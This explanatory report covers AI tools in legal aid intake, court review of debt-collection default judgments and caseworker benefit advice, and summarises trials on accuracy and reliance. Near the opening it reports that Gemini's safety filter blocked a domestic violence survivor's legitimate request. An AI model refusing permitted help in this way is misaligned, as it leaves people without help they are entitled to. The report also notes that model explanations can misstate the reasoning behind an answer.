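Safety filters can also block legitimate requests for help. In the Missouri study, Google's Gemini blocked a scenario about a domestic violence survivor whose landlord would not renew her lease after a call to the police about her boyfriend. Steenhuis and Harvey considered using a filter to detect dangerous applicants, but worried that it would screen out people reporting violence they had suffered. If a filter stops the conversation, the software should pass the applicant to a staff member.

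### Replacing rejection with a flag

An early version of Stanford's telephone intake system could end a hotline call by telling the caller that they did not qualify. The students removed that ability, which was the team's most important safety decision. The system now gives each caller a tentative eligibility flag, which a person reviews.

Hagan and Al Haider give two reasons for leaving rejections to a person. First, an automated screen could turn away a distressed caller whose case nobody has seen, the irreversible mistake that had led the team to put accuracy before speed. Second, the prospect of rejection gave callers a reason to enter false information, such as a lower income, to get past the screening. The second reason is plausible, but a caller who wants help still has some reason to misstate her situation when she knows that a person will decide.

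The team also made wrongful rejection a pass-or-fail test, so that a pleasant voice and a smooth call could not make up for it in an average score. The hotline's own paralegals still found a premature rejection that neither the simulated callers nor the students' fellow testers had caught.

San Bernardino's prototype follows a similar rule. One test applicant earned slightly too much but had a disability that might qualify her for an exception. The tool noted the income problem and referred her to staff. It did not turn away an eligible applicant in any of its 16 test scenarios, but that is a small test. Even if all 16 applicants had been eligible, a tool that wrongly rejects one in ten eligible applicants would have about a 19% chance of making no mistakes.

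Human review is worthwhile even when the answer looks obvious. A tester of the Oregon tool entered a request from someone who wanted their mother's ex-husband to leave the mother's house. Staff doubted that the applicant had any legal right to remove him, but the researchers thought it could be unethical for software to screen the applicant out. Every screen of the tool shows a telephone number.

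### How one hidden fact changes the outcome

One FETCH scenario begins with a woman who wants advice on separating from her partner after many disagreements. The hidden fact is that her partner has cut off her access to their bank account and will not let her have money. Suppose she applies to a legal aid office. She earns $9,000 a year and lives with two children and the partner, who earns $48,000.

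The tool's questions cover the children and the home but not abuse, and it classifies the problem as general family law. A fixed rule then adds the two incomes. The total of $57,000 is above the 2026 limit of $41,250 for a household of four, so a tool allowed to reject applicants would end the application there.

A tentative flag sends the application to a paralegal, but that alone may not prevent its rejection. The summary accurately reports a separation and an income over the limit, so if the paralegal only checks the arithmetic, she will confirm the rejection.

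The paralegal has to step in before the office treats the partner's income as decisive. She calls using the contact method the applicant has said is safe and asks the domestic violence questions, including whether anyone controls the applicant's money. The answer changes the category. It also changes the income calculation, because offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation must leave out an alleged abuser's income when they assess a victim. The applicant's own income of $9,000 is far below the limit. The paralegal can then deal with her immediate safety and pass the case to a supervisor, who decides whether the office can take it.

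A fixed set of questions would have revealed the same fact sooner, if the applicant had felt able to answer. The call gives her a second chance to answer.

### The cost of reviewing every rejection

The D.C. Bar Pro Bono Center receives about 1,300 calls a month. Before it introduced an AI telephone assistant, most calls went to voicemail, and one staff member, sometimes helped by an intern, spent 10 to 15 hours a week responding (Conrad, 2026, *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge*). That is only two or three minutes per call. The assistant gives information and referrals but doesn't judge the merits of a case. It passes callers to a person if they raise certain topics or become very frustrated, so someone still has to be available to take those calls.

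Suppose an office has 1,000 applicants a month. Interviewing each of them for 25 minutes would take 417 hours. If a tool conducts the interviews and flags 300 people as probably ineligible, staff would need 25 hours to read each flagged person's summary and transcript for five minutes, or 75 hours to call each of them for 15 minutes instead. In the Missouri test, 1 of GPT-4-turbo's 20 denials was wrong. At that rate, 15 of the 300 would be eligible, and finding all of them would take 1 hour 40 minutes of staff time per eligible person by reading, or 5 hours by calling. The estimate for reading is optimistic, because a transcript will not reveal a fact that the tool never asked about.

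A harder objection is that finding more eligible people does not provide more lawyers. *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* (Glover, 2025) reports that Boston offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away over 60% of requests for lack of resources. So some of the 15 would still be refused. But the office would at least choose whom to help based on need, and it could offer the others brief advice.

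Offices can spend less time on review by matching it to the reason for the flag. Confirming that someone lives outside the service area takes a minute, but staff should call applicants when the case involves family law, a possible exception to the income limit or an unclear story. They also have to review urgent cases first. If a tenant's deadline to answer an eviction lawsuit passes while a tentative flag awaits review, the delay has much the same effect as a rejection.

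## Making AI output easy to check, with a trial on default judgments

Suppose an AI tool reads a landlord's three-day notice and reports only that the notice is defective. A volunteer at an eviction clinic would still have to read the notice, recall what California law requires and look for the problem, so the tool would save her very little time. She could check the finding in under a minute if the tool also gave her the rule that a demand for rent must not include other charges, a sentence explaining that this notice adds an "administrative charge" of $75, and the exact line from the notice. Clicking the quotation should open the notice at that line so that she can read the text around it.

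She can use the quotation to check whether the landlord wrote those words. She may notice from the rule that the tool has applied an old version of the law. The reason connects the quotation to the rule, and misreadings tend to show up there, for example when the charge appears in a paragraph that only describes the lease and contains no demand.

Stanford students built a tool to detect defects in eviction notices. It gives a statute, a reason and a quotation for each defect it flags or rules out, so that a supervising lawyer can review a case in a few minutes. According to Hagan and Al Haider, the students came to think that this record was worth more than the detector itself. A reviewer who sees only the flags has no quick way to find a defect that the tool missed. Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* argues that courts need the same record from their own software, including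 the reason it did not flag an issue. The legal aid office that worked with the expungement team refused an early version of the team's screener because it gave verdicts without the statutory reasoning.

### Why a fluent explanation can mislead

A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites evidence that the reasoning a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Explanations helped more when they gave people the evidence to verify a recommendation themselves.

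A tool might explain that a notice is defective "because it demands more than the rent owed". This plausible explanation would read the same whether the model had found a late fee, misread a figure or simply named a common defect. A reviewer would need to see the relevant line from the notice to tell which had happened.

People also tend to overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. An icon beside each AI-written statement opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph and highlights the supporting text. In a test with 16 people, readers finished faster than with an ordinary PDF and felt that they understood the decision better, but their scores on comprehension questions did not reliably differ. The test was too small to rule out a modest improvement,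 and it cannot isolate the effect of the links because the tool also had summaries, timelines and diagrams. Still, an office that wants to know whether a tool helps its reviewers should measure how many errors they find, because reviewers may overestimate how well they understood the file.

Another approach is to show only the original text, because a summary may lose small differences in wording that can matter in law, such as "will" in place of "shall". *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) describes interviews with legal experts about prototypes that only retrieve the original text or change how it looks on the screen, for example by making some words more prominent. The reader can skim the prominent words and still see the full sentence.

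None of these designs makes a hurried reviewer open the source, which is why some developers add forced pauses and warnings.

### Errors of omission

Citations help a reviewer check what an output contains, but not what it leaves out, because omitted facts have no citation to check. For example, the letter that left out a tenant's support animal did so because the conversation had outgrown the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The tool gave no warning. A lawyer reading the letter would have no reason to suspect an omission, and the landlord would have no duty to act on a request that was not in it.

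The students' remedy is to draft from a saved record of facts, but the software can miss a fact earlier, when it fills in the record. Someone who knows what the tenant said has to check the record, and the best person is usually the tenant. A paralegal can read her the list of requests and ask whether anything is missing.

The students also concluded that a lawyer should review the conversation as well as the letter. The chatbot might have drifted into legal advice or collected sensitive information it did not need, and neither problem would appear in the letter. Lawyers at the partner organisation spend 30 to 60 minutes drafting such a letter by hand, so reading a long chat in full could use up much of the time saved. An office could compromise by checking the record every time and reading the whole conversation only for a random sample of letters and for any with an unusually long chat.

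A report that something is absent is similarly hard to check. If the tool reports that a 55-page file contains no proof of when a debtor last paid, no quotation can confirm that. The reviewer needs to know which pages the tool searched and may have to look through the rest.

### The debt cases in Los Angeles

When a debt collector asks for a default judgment, court staff mainly look for missing proof. Many of these collectors are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from banks and other lenders and then sue to collect them. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so usually nobody points out when a debt is too old or the amount is wrong. California law requires debt buyers to document the debt before they can win by default, and the court has to check that they have.

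The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, has its staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that its research attorneys, lawyers who work for the judges, spend an average of four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements. Few courts do even this much, and Stanford Law School, whose researchers work with the court, calls Los Angeles a national leader for having staff check the requests.

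To find out how well this review worked, the researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They wrote detailed guidelines with judges and research attorneys, then trained law students to apply them. Three students assessed each case independently, spending an average of 14 minutes on it, and the researchers used the majority answer. They found that:

- 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed after the legal time limit;
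- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount;
- 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected first.

If the 4% held for all 30,000 requests, the court would be granting about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused, each of which could lead to deductions from someone's wages. This estimate is rough because the audit covered only debt buyers and the 4% represents about eight of 188 cases. But the court's review seemed to stop very few requests. The sample included 92 cases that the researchers drew from requests for judgment, and the court granted all of them, although six had a major defect.

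### How the Default Assistant works

The researchers built a tool, the Default Assistant, that checks each case against seven requirements and recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied. Staff attorneys and judges still make the decision. Each requirement has several parts, and it fails if any part fails. For the date of last payment, for example, the debt buyer must state the date in the complaint, the document that starts the lawsuit. A sworn declaration must contain evidence of that date, and the debt buyer must have sued within four years of it.

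The tool works through each part as follows:

1. Software converts the court file into text, including scanned pages and tables, and divides it by page.
2. A search retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to the question, depending on the requirement.
3. A language model picks out the quotations and tables it needs to answer the question.
4. Conventional software looks for each of these in the file. It replaces the model's version with the text copied from the file, and discards anything it cannot find.
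5. The model writes its recommendation and a short explanation, using only the quotations that remain.

In one example, the tool reports that the complaint gives 4 December 2022 as the date of last payment. It quotes the sentence and links to page 2 of the complaint, which the reviewer can open with the quotation highlighted.

A model that answers first and looks for support later may attach a real quotation that has little to do with its answer. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which models made fewer unsupported claims when they selected evidence before writing than when they produced the answer and citations together.

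The fourth step should prevent the tool from inventing a quotation, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the conclusion. In the example, the sentence from the complaint proves only that the debt buyer stated a date. The reviewer has to look in the declaration for evidence that the date is right. The tool may also miss a page. Such failures were rare in the 20 cases the researchers used for development, but when the tool retrieves ten pages of a 55-page file and finds no evidence, it has not considered the other 45 pages.

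### The trial with 66 law students

The researchers tested the Default Assistant in a four-hour session with 66 law students. A research attorney from the court helped design the 80 minutes of training, which included practice on real files. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool. Both groups used a website with the same checklist and case files, and each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. This produced 204 case reviews per group, which the researchers compared with the majority answers from trained assistants.

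Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Their accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, cutting errors by nearly half. They were only slightly more confident, and that difference could have been due to chance.

| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
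| Date of last payment, and lawsuit within four years | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Contract or statement showing agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
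| Request for judgment consistent with the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the payment date, where students made 47% fewer errors, the balance (62% fewer) and the address (48% fewer). A reviewer has to search several pages for each of these facts, and confirming a date on a highlighted line is much quicker than finding it. The tool saved little time on the contract or statement, which a reviewer can usually find in one place. Tracing the owners of the debt takes more reasoning, and the time saving there was not statistically significant either.

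Students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements and slightly worse on the other, which was whether the request was consistent with the complaint. On average, their review added only about one percentage point to the tool's accuracy, and the researchers did not show that this difference was more than chance.

### What the accuracy figures hide

In each group's reviews, 89 of the 1,428 items, or about 6%, were defective. A reviewer who marked every item as satisfied would have been right 94% of the time, the same as the average accuracy of the students with the tool, but would have caught no defects. The separate rates for defective and sound items are therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

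These rates imply that students working alone caught 67 of the 89 defects, and students with the tool caught 75. The number of sound items that students wrongly rejected fell from about 145 to 77, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the reduction in errors. Even with the tool, more than four in ten of the students' rejections over the payment date were wrong.

Fewer false alarms are useful because each one delays a valid claim and makes work for the court. But the audit had found the opposite problem in Los Angeles, where staff let defective requests through, and the evidence that the tool would help with that is weaker. Six of the eight additional defects that students caught with the tool were requests that did not match the complaint. Students caught 17 of 18 of these with the tool and 11 of 18 without it. For defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, they caught 9 of 11 with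 the tool and 8 of 11 without it.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that the tool might help the court more than it helped the students. The students were already inclined to reject cases, so they had less room to improve at catching defects. Court staff who approve nearly everything have more to gain, if they act on the tool's warnings.

The trial also found some over-reliance. The tool was wrong on about 7% of items, and students who used it corrected most of these mistakes. But students without the tool tended to do slightly better on those items, which suggests that a few wrong recommendations misled people who would otherwise have answered correctly. The benefit from correct recommendations was much larger. Because the tool made so few mistakes, the trial gives only a rough idea of how reviewers respond to bad recommendations. An experiment with caseworkers examined this more directly.

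Some of the remaining errors may not have been errors. The researchers used the majority answer of their trained assistants as the answer key, but the assistants agreed with each other about the payment date in only 88% of cases. Students with the tool were also 88% accurate on that requirement, so the answer key may not have been reliable enough to measure much higher accuracy.

### Would it work in the court?

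The students were new to this work, while many court staff have reviewed hundreds of cases and had feedback from judges. Experienced staff may spot a bad recommendation more easily, but they may also gain less from a tool that finds things they already know how to find. The comparison is still reasonable because the court is considering giving this work to law clerks, who are often recent graduates.

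Time is a bigger difference between the students and court attorneys. Based on the averages, students took about 5.8 minutes to check all seven requirements without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. Court attorneys already average about four minutes a case, so the court should not assume that the tool would cut that by a quarter. The court might instead get more accurate reviews in the same time, which could be more valuable. If staff have to rush without the tool, it might improve their accuracy more than it improved the students'. But if staff with and without the tool both use all the time available, the tool would not save any time.

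The website marked any item a student had not finished within ten minutes as satisfied. This was usually correct, because most items were in order, but it counted as a miss when the item was defective. Students without the tool worked more slowly, so they probably ran out of time more often. They may have missed some defects because they never reached those items.

Both groups also had a checklist that is not part of the court's standard procedure. The students working alone caught 8 of the 11 most serious defects with the checklist and more time. A court could try a checklist before it buys any software. Giving some staff only the checklist in a future trial would show how much the AI adds.

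The session was also too short to show what happens when staff use the tool every day. They might stop opening the quotations after several weeks of mostly correct recommendations, or ignore good advice after a few memorable mistakes. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the Los Angeles court, where their work began in 2024. Stanford University (2026) announced new funding for that work in August.

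Two other concerns are whether the tool treats defendants equally and whether the court can keep it up to date. The researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names associated with different races and genders, and the tool's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. They have not tested whether addresses or spending patterns affect its accuracy. Some judges are considering a stricter interpretation of the rules on evidence, so the researchers made each requirement separate and editable. But changing software takes more skill than changing a written guideline, which could discourage the court from revising its rules.

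Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) gives higher figures for the same trial, reporting that AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%. These figures match the best results for single requirements in an earlier version of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, which was based on an audit of 100 cases. The later results imply average reductions of about 46% in errors and 26% in time.

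### Earlier trials of legal work

Worledge and colleagues believe their trial may be the first on a legal task in which AI made people both substantially faster and more accurate. Earlier trials mostly found gains in speed. Those trials used models that are now well out of date, but they help explain why the form of an output matters.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, in which 206 law students were asked to read three complaints and answer detailed questions about them. Some students received a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint. Others saw the complaint with words shaded according to how much each had influenced the model's summary. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither.

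Shading reduced the average time by 29.7%, from 22 minutes to 16, and accuracy stayed between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The summaries saved no time, probably because a single sentence could not answer a question such as where a debt company had its address for service, so students still had to go back to the complaint. Students who had both were slower than those with shading alone, though the evidence for that difference was weaker. It is less clear why the shading helped, since the researchers found some evidence that it did not simply point to the answers.

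This experiment supports having reviewers work closely with the original document, but it cannot show whether shading protects them from the AI's mistakes, because the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had judged good enough to publish. Of 100 randomly selected complaints, 58 met that standard. Nielsen and colleagues call the effect of bad output an important question for later work.

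*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of improving on an ordinary chatbot. Vincent AI used retrieval-augmented generation to answer from legal sources. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The trial involved 127 law students and six tasks, such as writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025).

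LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reported the first results, in which both tools improved overall work quality on four of the six tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Students also finished five of the tasks faster. But work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained 3, about as many as work done without AI. Vincent AI's retrieval therefore seemed to limit false statements, while o1-preview's reasoning did more to deepen the legal analysis. Current tools often combine retrieval with a reasoning model.

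The improvements were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. A supervisor who is used to treating careless writing as a sign of careless research could therefore miss errors in well-written work. o1-preview did improve accuracy on one task, in which students analysed a single complaint. As in the default judgment trial, the file they were given contained the facts they needed.

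AI output still needs checking when the tool retrieves sources. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw.

In a more recent trial, about 100 Minnesota law students wrote a legal analysis without AI, then used AI to revise it. Some had used AI earlier to bring together the source material, and they wrote better analyses than the rest before revising, so the early help had not weakened their reasoning. Revising with AI often improved weak memos but made some strong ones worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. A lawyer who asks a tool to improve a sound draft should therefore have it mark every change, so that she can compare each one with her original wording and reject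 any that make the draft worse.

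## How closely caseworkers follow correct and incorrect AI suggestions

The AI tool in the default judgment trial made too few mistakes to show how people respond to bad recommendations. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which suggestions would be wrong. They gave caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a test on food assistance, with suggestions that were right between 53% and 100% of the time. Wrong suggestions roughly halved the caseworkers' chance of answering correctly. Caseworkers given almost perfect suggestions still scored only 76%, because they ignored many correct ones.

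### The experiment

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The caseworkers in the experiment explain its rules and help people apply, while government staff decide who qualifies. A caseworker may deal with a dozen or more programmes, so she can't be an expert in all of them. Many advisers in legal aid and advice charities are in the same position.

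The researchers wanted questions hard enough that a caseworker might turn to a chatbot. They started with federal records of common mistakes in SNAP cases, such as leaving out income or misapplying a deduction. GPT-4 drafted questions about these mistakes, SNAP auditors revised them, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client who receives disability or retirement benefits can do this, but a younger client without a disability cannot.

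Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers with an average of about four years' experience each answered 45 multiple-choice questions. The researchers randomly assigned 31 to work without suggestions and 94 to see an AI suggestion with every question. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had written the suggestions beforehand. SNAP experts helped choose the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, where the models had made mistakes, the most plausible wrong one. The researchers could then set the accuracy of each caseworker's suggestions to one of ten levels by choosing which versions she saw. Both models are now old, but that matters less here because the experiment measured how people respond to a given level of accuracy.

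| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Average caseworker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even the low-quality suggestions helped on average. The suggestions made no meaningful difference to speed, as caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. A real chatbot would probably be slower, because the caseworker would have to write a question and perhaps rephrase it.

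### Correct suggestions that caseworkers ignored

A caseworker who copied every high-quality suggestion would have scored 98% on average. Caseworkers in this group actually averaged 76%, so they passed up about 10 correct answers out of 45. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored only 65%, though this was far better than the 22% scored by caseworkers working alone.

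Caseworkers' scores rose with the accuracy of the AI suggestions, but began to lag behind it at around 80% accuracy and fell well behind above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this pattern the "AI underreliance plateau".

The gap between the accuracy of the suggestions and caseworkers' scores is clear, but the evidence that scores level off as suggestions improve is weaker. High-quality suggestions were 11 points more accurate than medium-quality ones, and caseworkers who saw them scored only 3 points higher. With 17 caseworkers in the medium group, chance could easily have hidden a larger difference. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the results, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy added about 0.57 points to a caseworker's score. That line explains slightly more of the variation in scores than the three quality groups do. More accurate suggestions may therefore keep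 helping, but by only a little over half as much as they would if caseworkers followed them all.

### Wrong suggestions that caseworkers followed

For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion, so they could compare how caseworkers responded to each:

| Difficulty | Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% |
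| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All | 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The last column shows the caseworkers' catch rate, or how often they answered correctly despite an incorrect suggestion. It was 19%, half the 38% accuracy without suggestions and slightly worse than random guessing among four or five options. Incorrect suggestions reduced accuracy most on the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. Correct suggestions helped most on the hard questions.

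The split by difficulty exaggerates both effects somewhat. The researchers labelled questions as easy or hard after the experiment, based on how well the unaided caseworkers had done. On average, about 16 of them answered each question, so a few lucky guesses could make a question look easy and the fall look steeper. Also, only four easy questions had a wrong suggestion.

The comparison is more reliable for the three questions that all 125 caseworkers answered. Caseworkers got 58% of these right with no suggestion, 82% with a correct suggestion and 25% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, a large drop even without splitting the questions by difficulty.

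Caseworkers did worst when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as with the medical travel costs. They answered 33% of these questions correctly on their own and only 7% when the suggestion was wrong. On the other questions, the figures were 51% and 20%. Only four questions depended on the client's circumstances, but much of legal aid work involves similar questions. An adviser who reads a fluent statement of the general rule may not notice that her client is an exception.

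### Why following more often raised scores

Caseworkers could have followed incorrect suggestions and rejected correct ones simply because they followed both at about the same rate. They reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between better and worse chatbots. Caseworkers who had agreed with more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to agree with the next one.

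Caseworkers also could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They had little evidence to judge by, since the suggestions came without sources and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

A simple model fits these results. Suppose a caseworker adopts the suggestion on some share of the questions, *r*, without knowing which suggestions are good, and answers the rest herself. If *a* is the chance that a suggestion is right and *w* is the chance that she is right on her own, her expected score is:

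*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *w*

The unaided caseworkers scored 49%, so *w* is 0.49. The researchers' straight line implies that *r* is about 0.57. With these values, the model predicts scores of 57%, 70% and 77% for the three groups, close to the actual 57%, 73% and 76%. *r* is lower than the 70% that caseworkers reported because caseworkers also agree with some suggestions that match the answers they would have given anyway.

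By the same reasoning, the scores on the three questions that everyone answered imply that caseworkers adopted about 56% of the correct suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones, so they showed almost no sign of being able to tell the two apart.

In this model, following more suggestions raises the score whenever the suggestions are more accurate than the caseworker's own answers. This was always true on average in the experiment, because even the worst chatbot was right 53% of the time. With suggestions that are 73% accurate, a caseworker who adopts half of them would score 61%, and one who adopts nine in ten would score 71%, even if neither can tell which suggestions are correct.

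This also explains why caseworkers who thought their chatbot was more accurate scored higher, even after the researchers accounted for its actual accuracy. Their confidence was poorly founded, but it probably led them to follow a chatbot that was right more often than they were.

The same habit would make an expert less accurate. Suppose a housing lawyer would get 90% of questions right on her own and has a tool that is 80% accurate. If she adopted 57% of its suggestions, regardless of whether they were correct, her score would fall to about 84%. The experiment therefore doesn't justify telling all staff to trust AI more.

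A chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for public services, inspired the experiment and answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. Under the model, caseworkers using a tool this accurate would get about 31 out of 100 questions wrong. On 19 of these, the tool would have suggested the right answer. On the other 12, the tool would be wrong, and caseworkers would have got about 4 of them right without it.

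If caseworkers followed every suggestion, they would make only 15 mistakes, but they would catch none of the tool's errors, so an office that relied on them to check the tool's output would have no safeguard.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that caseworkers not using correct suggestions will be the much larger problem as chatbots improve. That is probably right if every mistake counts equally, but the consequences for clients differ. When a caseworker ignores a correct suggestion, the client is no worse off than before the office had the tool. A wrong suggestion can persuade a caseworker to tell an eligible family not to apply, when she would otherwise have given them the right answer. An office may reasonably accept several unused correct suggestions to avoid one such mistake.

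### How far the results apply

In their ordinary work, 45% of the caseworkers use Google more than once a day. If they had been free to look up the rules, they might have caught more wrong suggestions. They would probably also have scored better without AI, which would have left less room for it to help.

The questions were deliberately difficult, and caseworkers said only about half reflected situations they meet day to day. AI would probably help less with more routine questions because staff would already know more of the answers. There would also be more correct answers that a wrong suggestion could lead staff to change.

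Multiple choice probably made the task easier than real advice work. The correct answer was always among the options, so a caseworker given a wrong suggestion might still recognise the right one, but clients' questions don come with options. The format also helped Nava's chatbot, which answered 85% of questions correctly in multiple-choice form but only 76% when the researchers removed the options and asked for a written answer.

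On the other hand, the wrong suggestions may have been unusually hard to spot, because experts had helped pick the most plausible ones. A caseworker might notice a more obvious mistake. But developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, so the errors that remain in a good tool could be much like the ones in the experiment.

Halfway through, the researchers checked whether caseworkers were paying attention by telling them to choose a particular wrong answer, and 37% failed to do so. The researchers kept these people in the main results because caseworkers face competing demands at work too. Inattention doesn't explain the over-reliance, though. Among those who passed the check, accuracy on the easy questions fell from 79% with no suggestion to 24% with a wrong one.

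Tiredness may have made the average benefit look larger. The unaided caseworkers became less accurate as the test went on, while those with suggestions improved slightly. The estimates imply that the advantage from suggestions grew from about 13 percentage points at the start to about 30 at the end. An adviser who looks up one or two rules a day might gain closer to 13 points. Staff near the end of a long shift might gain more, but they would also be less able to check the answers.

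### The chatbot in everyday use

Nava also tested its chatbot with working caseworkers in Los Angeles by adding it to the Benefit Navigator, a website they use to look up nearly 40 benefit programmes and tax credits (Nava PBC, *Introducing our pilot with Imagine LA*, 2025). Unlike the suggestions in the experiment, the chatbot's answers came from selected sources and quoted them directly.

The pilot lasted 14 weeks and involved 61 caseworkers at six organisations. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access to the chatbot used it. These users sent an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week, and use declined over time. The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging use and colleagues helped one another. Use was higher at sites that dealt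 with clients quickly than at those that supported them over a long period.

Caseworkers had several reasons for not using the chatbot, according to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025). Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed. Others thought they already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried that the rules might be out of date. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines.

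Not all of this was under-reliance. A caseworker who needs a shelter's telephone number loses nothing by ignoring a tool that cannot provide it. But a caseworker who wrongly believes she knows a rule will not think to ask, so she will not see the correct answer. The experiment could not measure this problem because the 94 caseworkers who received suggestions saw one for every question, whether or not they would have asked.

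The pilot's evidence that the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier was inconclusive, partly because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey. Chen and colleagues report that 40% of respondents were likely to recommend the chatbot to coworkers and that its Net Promoter Score, the percentage likely to recommend it minus the percentage unlikely to, was 11. This implies that about 29% were unlikely to recommend it.

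### What the 40% headline means

The Nava evaluation's most prominent result, an average 40% improvement in caseworkers' accuracy, comes from an experiment in which caseworkers saw prepared suggestions and did not use the chatbot itself. The evaluation nevertheless attributes the improvement to the chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* repeats the figure and attributes it to the experiment and the pilot together.

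Caseworkers' average score rose from 49% to 70% with suggestions, a gain of 21 percentage points, or about 44% of the original score. The headline figure of 40% therefore appears to be a rounded or slightly more cautious estimate of the relative increase. It is easy to mistake for a gain of 40 percentage points, which would have taken the average to 89%.

Either way, the average depends heavily on the experiment's design, because more than half of the caseworkers who received suggestions saw ones that were at least 96% accurate. Nava's own chatbot would have scored between 76% and 82% on the sets of 45 questions that caseworkers answered. At that accuracy, the researchers' straight line predicts that caseworkers would score 65% to 68%, a gain of 16 to 19 points. That would be a substantial improvement, but about a third of their answers would still be wrong.

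User ratings would not have revealed this. In the experiment, three quarters of the caseworkers who received suggestions called them very or extremely helpful, although they could not judge how accurate the suggestions were. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, found a similar problem in a randomised trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The AI tool suggested topics to investigate and drafted follow-up questions for workers and employers. Staff rated it highly, and the questions they produced with it were better than those in past cases. But colleagues working without AI under the same test conditions did just as well and worked just as quickly.

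An office that compared AI-assisted work only with its old files would have credited the tool with an improvement that staff could achieve without it. The tool may have made work more consistent across staff, which could still be useful.

### Why the law students caught more errors

Law students in the default judgment trial corrected most of the AI tool's mistakes, while the caseworkers corrected about one in five. With the tool, the students spent about 37 seconds on each legal requirement, almost exactly as long as the caseworkers spent on each question, so slower work does not explain the difference.

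The most obvious difference is that the students could check the evidence. If the tool reported the wrong payment date, a student could open the quoted page and read the date herself. A caseworker who doubted a suggestion about medical expenses could check it only against her memory of the rules.

The students had also come straight from training on the requirements they were about to check, and Worledge and colleagues gave them printed reference materials to use during the session. The caseworkers had more job experience, but much of it was with other programmes, and they received no comparable preparation. Without AI, the students answered about 88% of questions correctly and the caseworkers 49%, so the students were better placed to notice a wrong suggestion.

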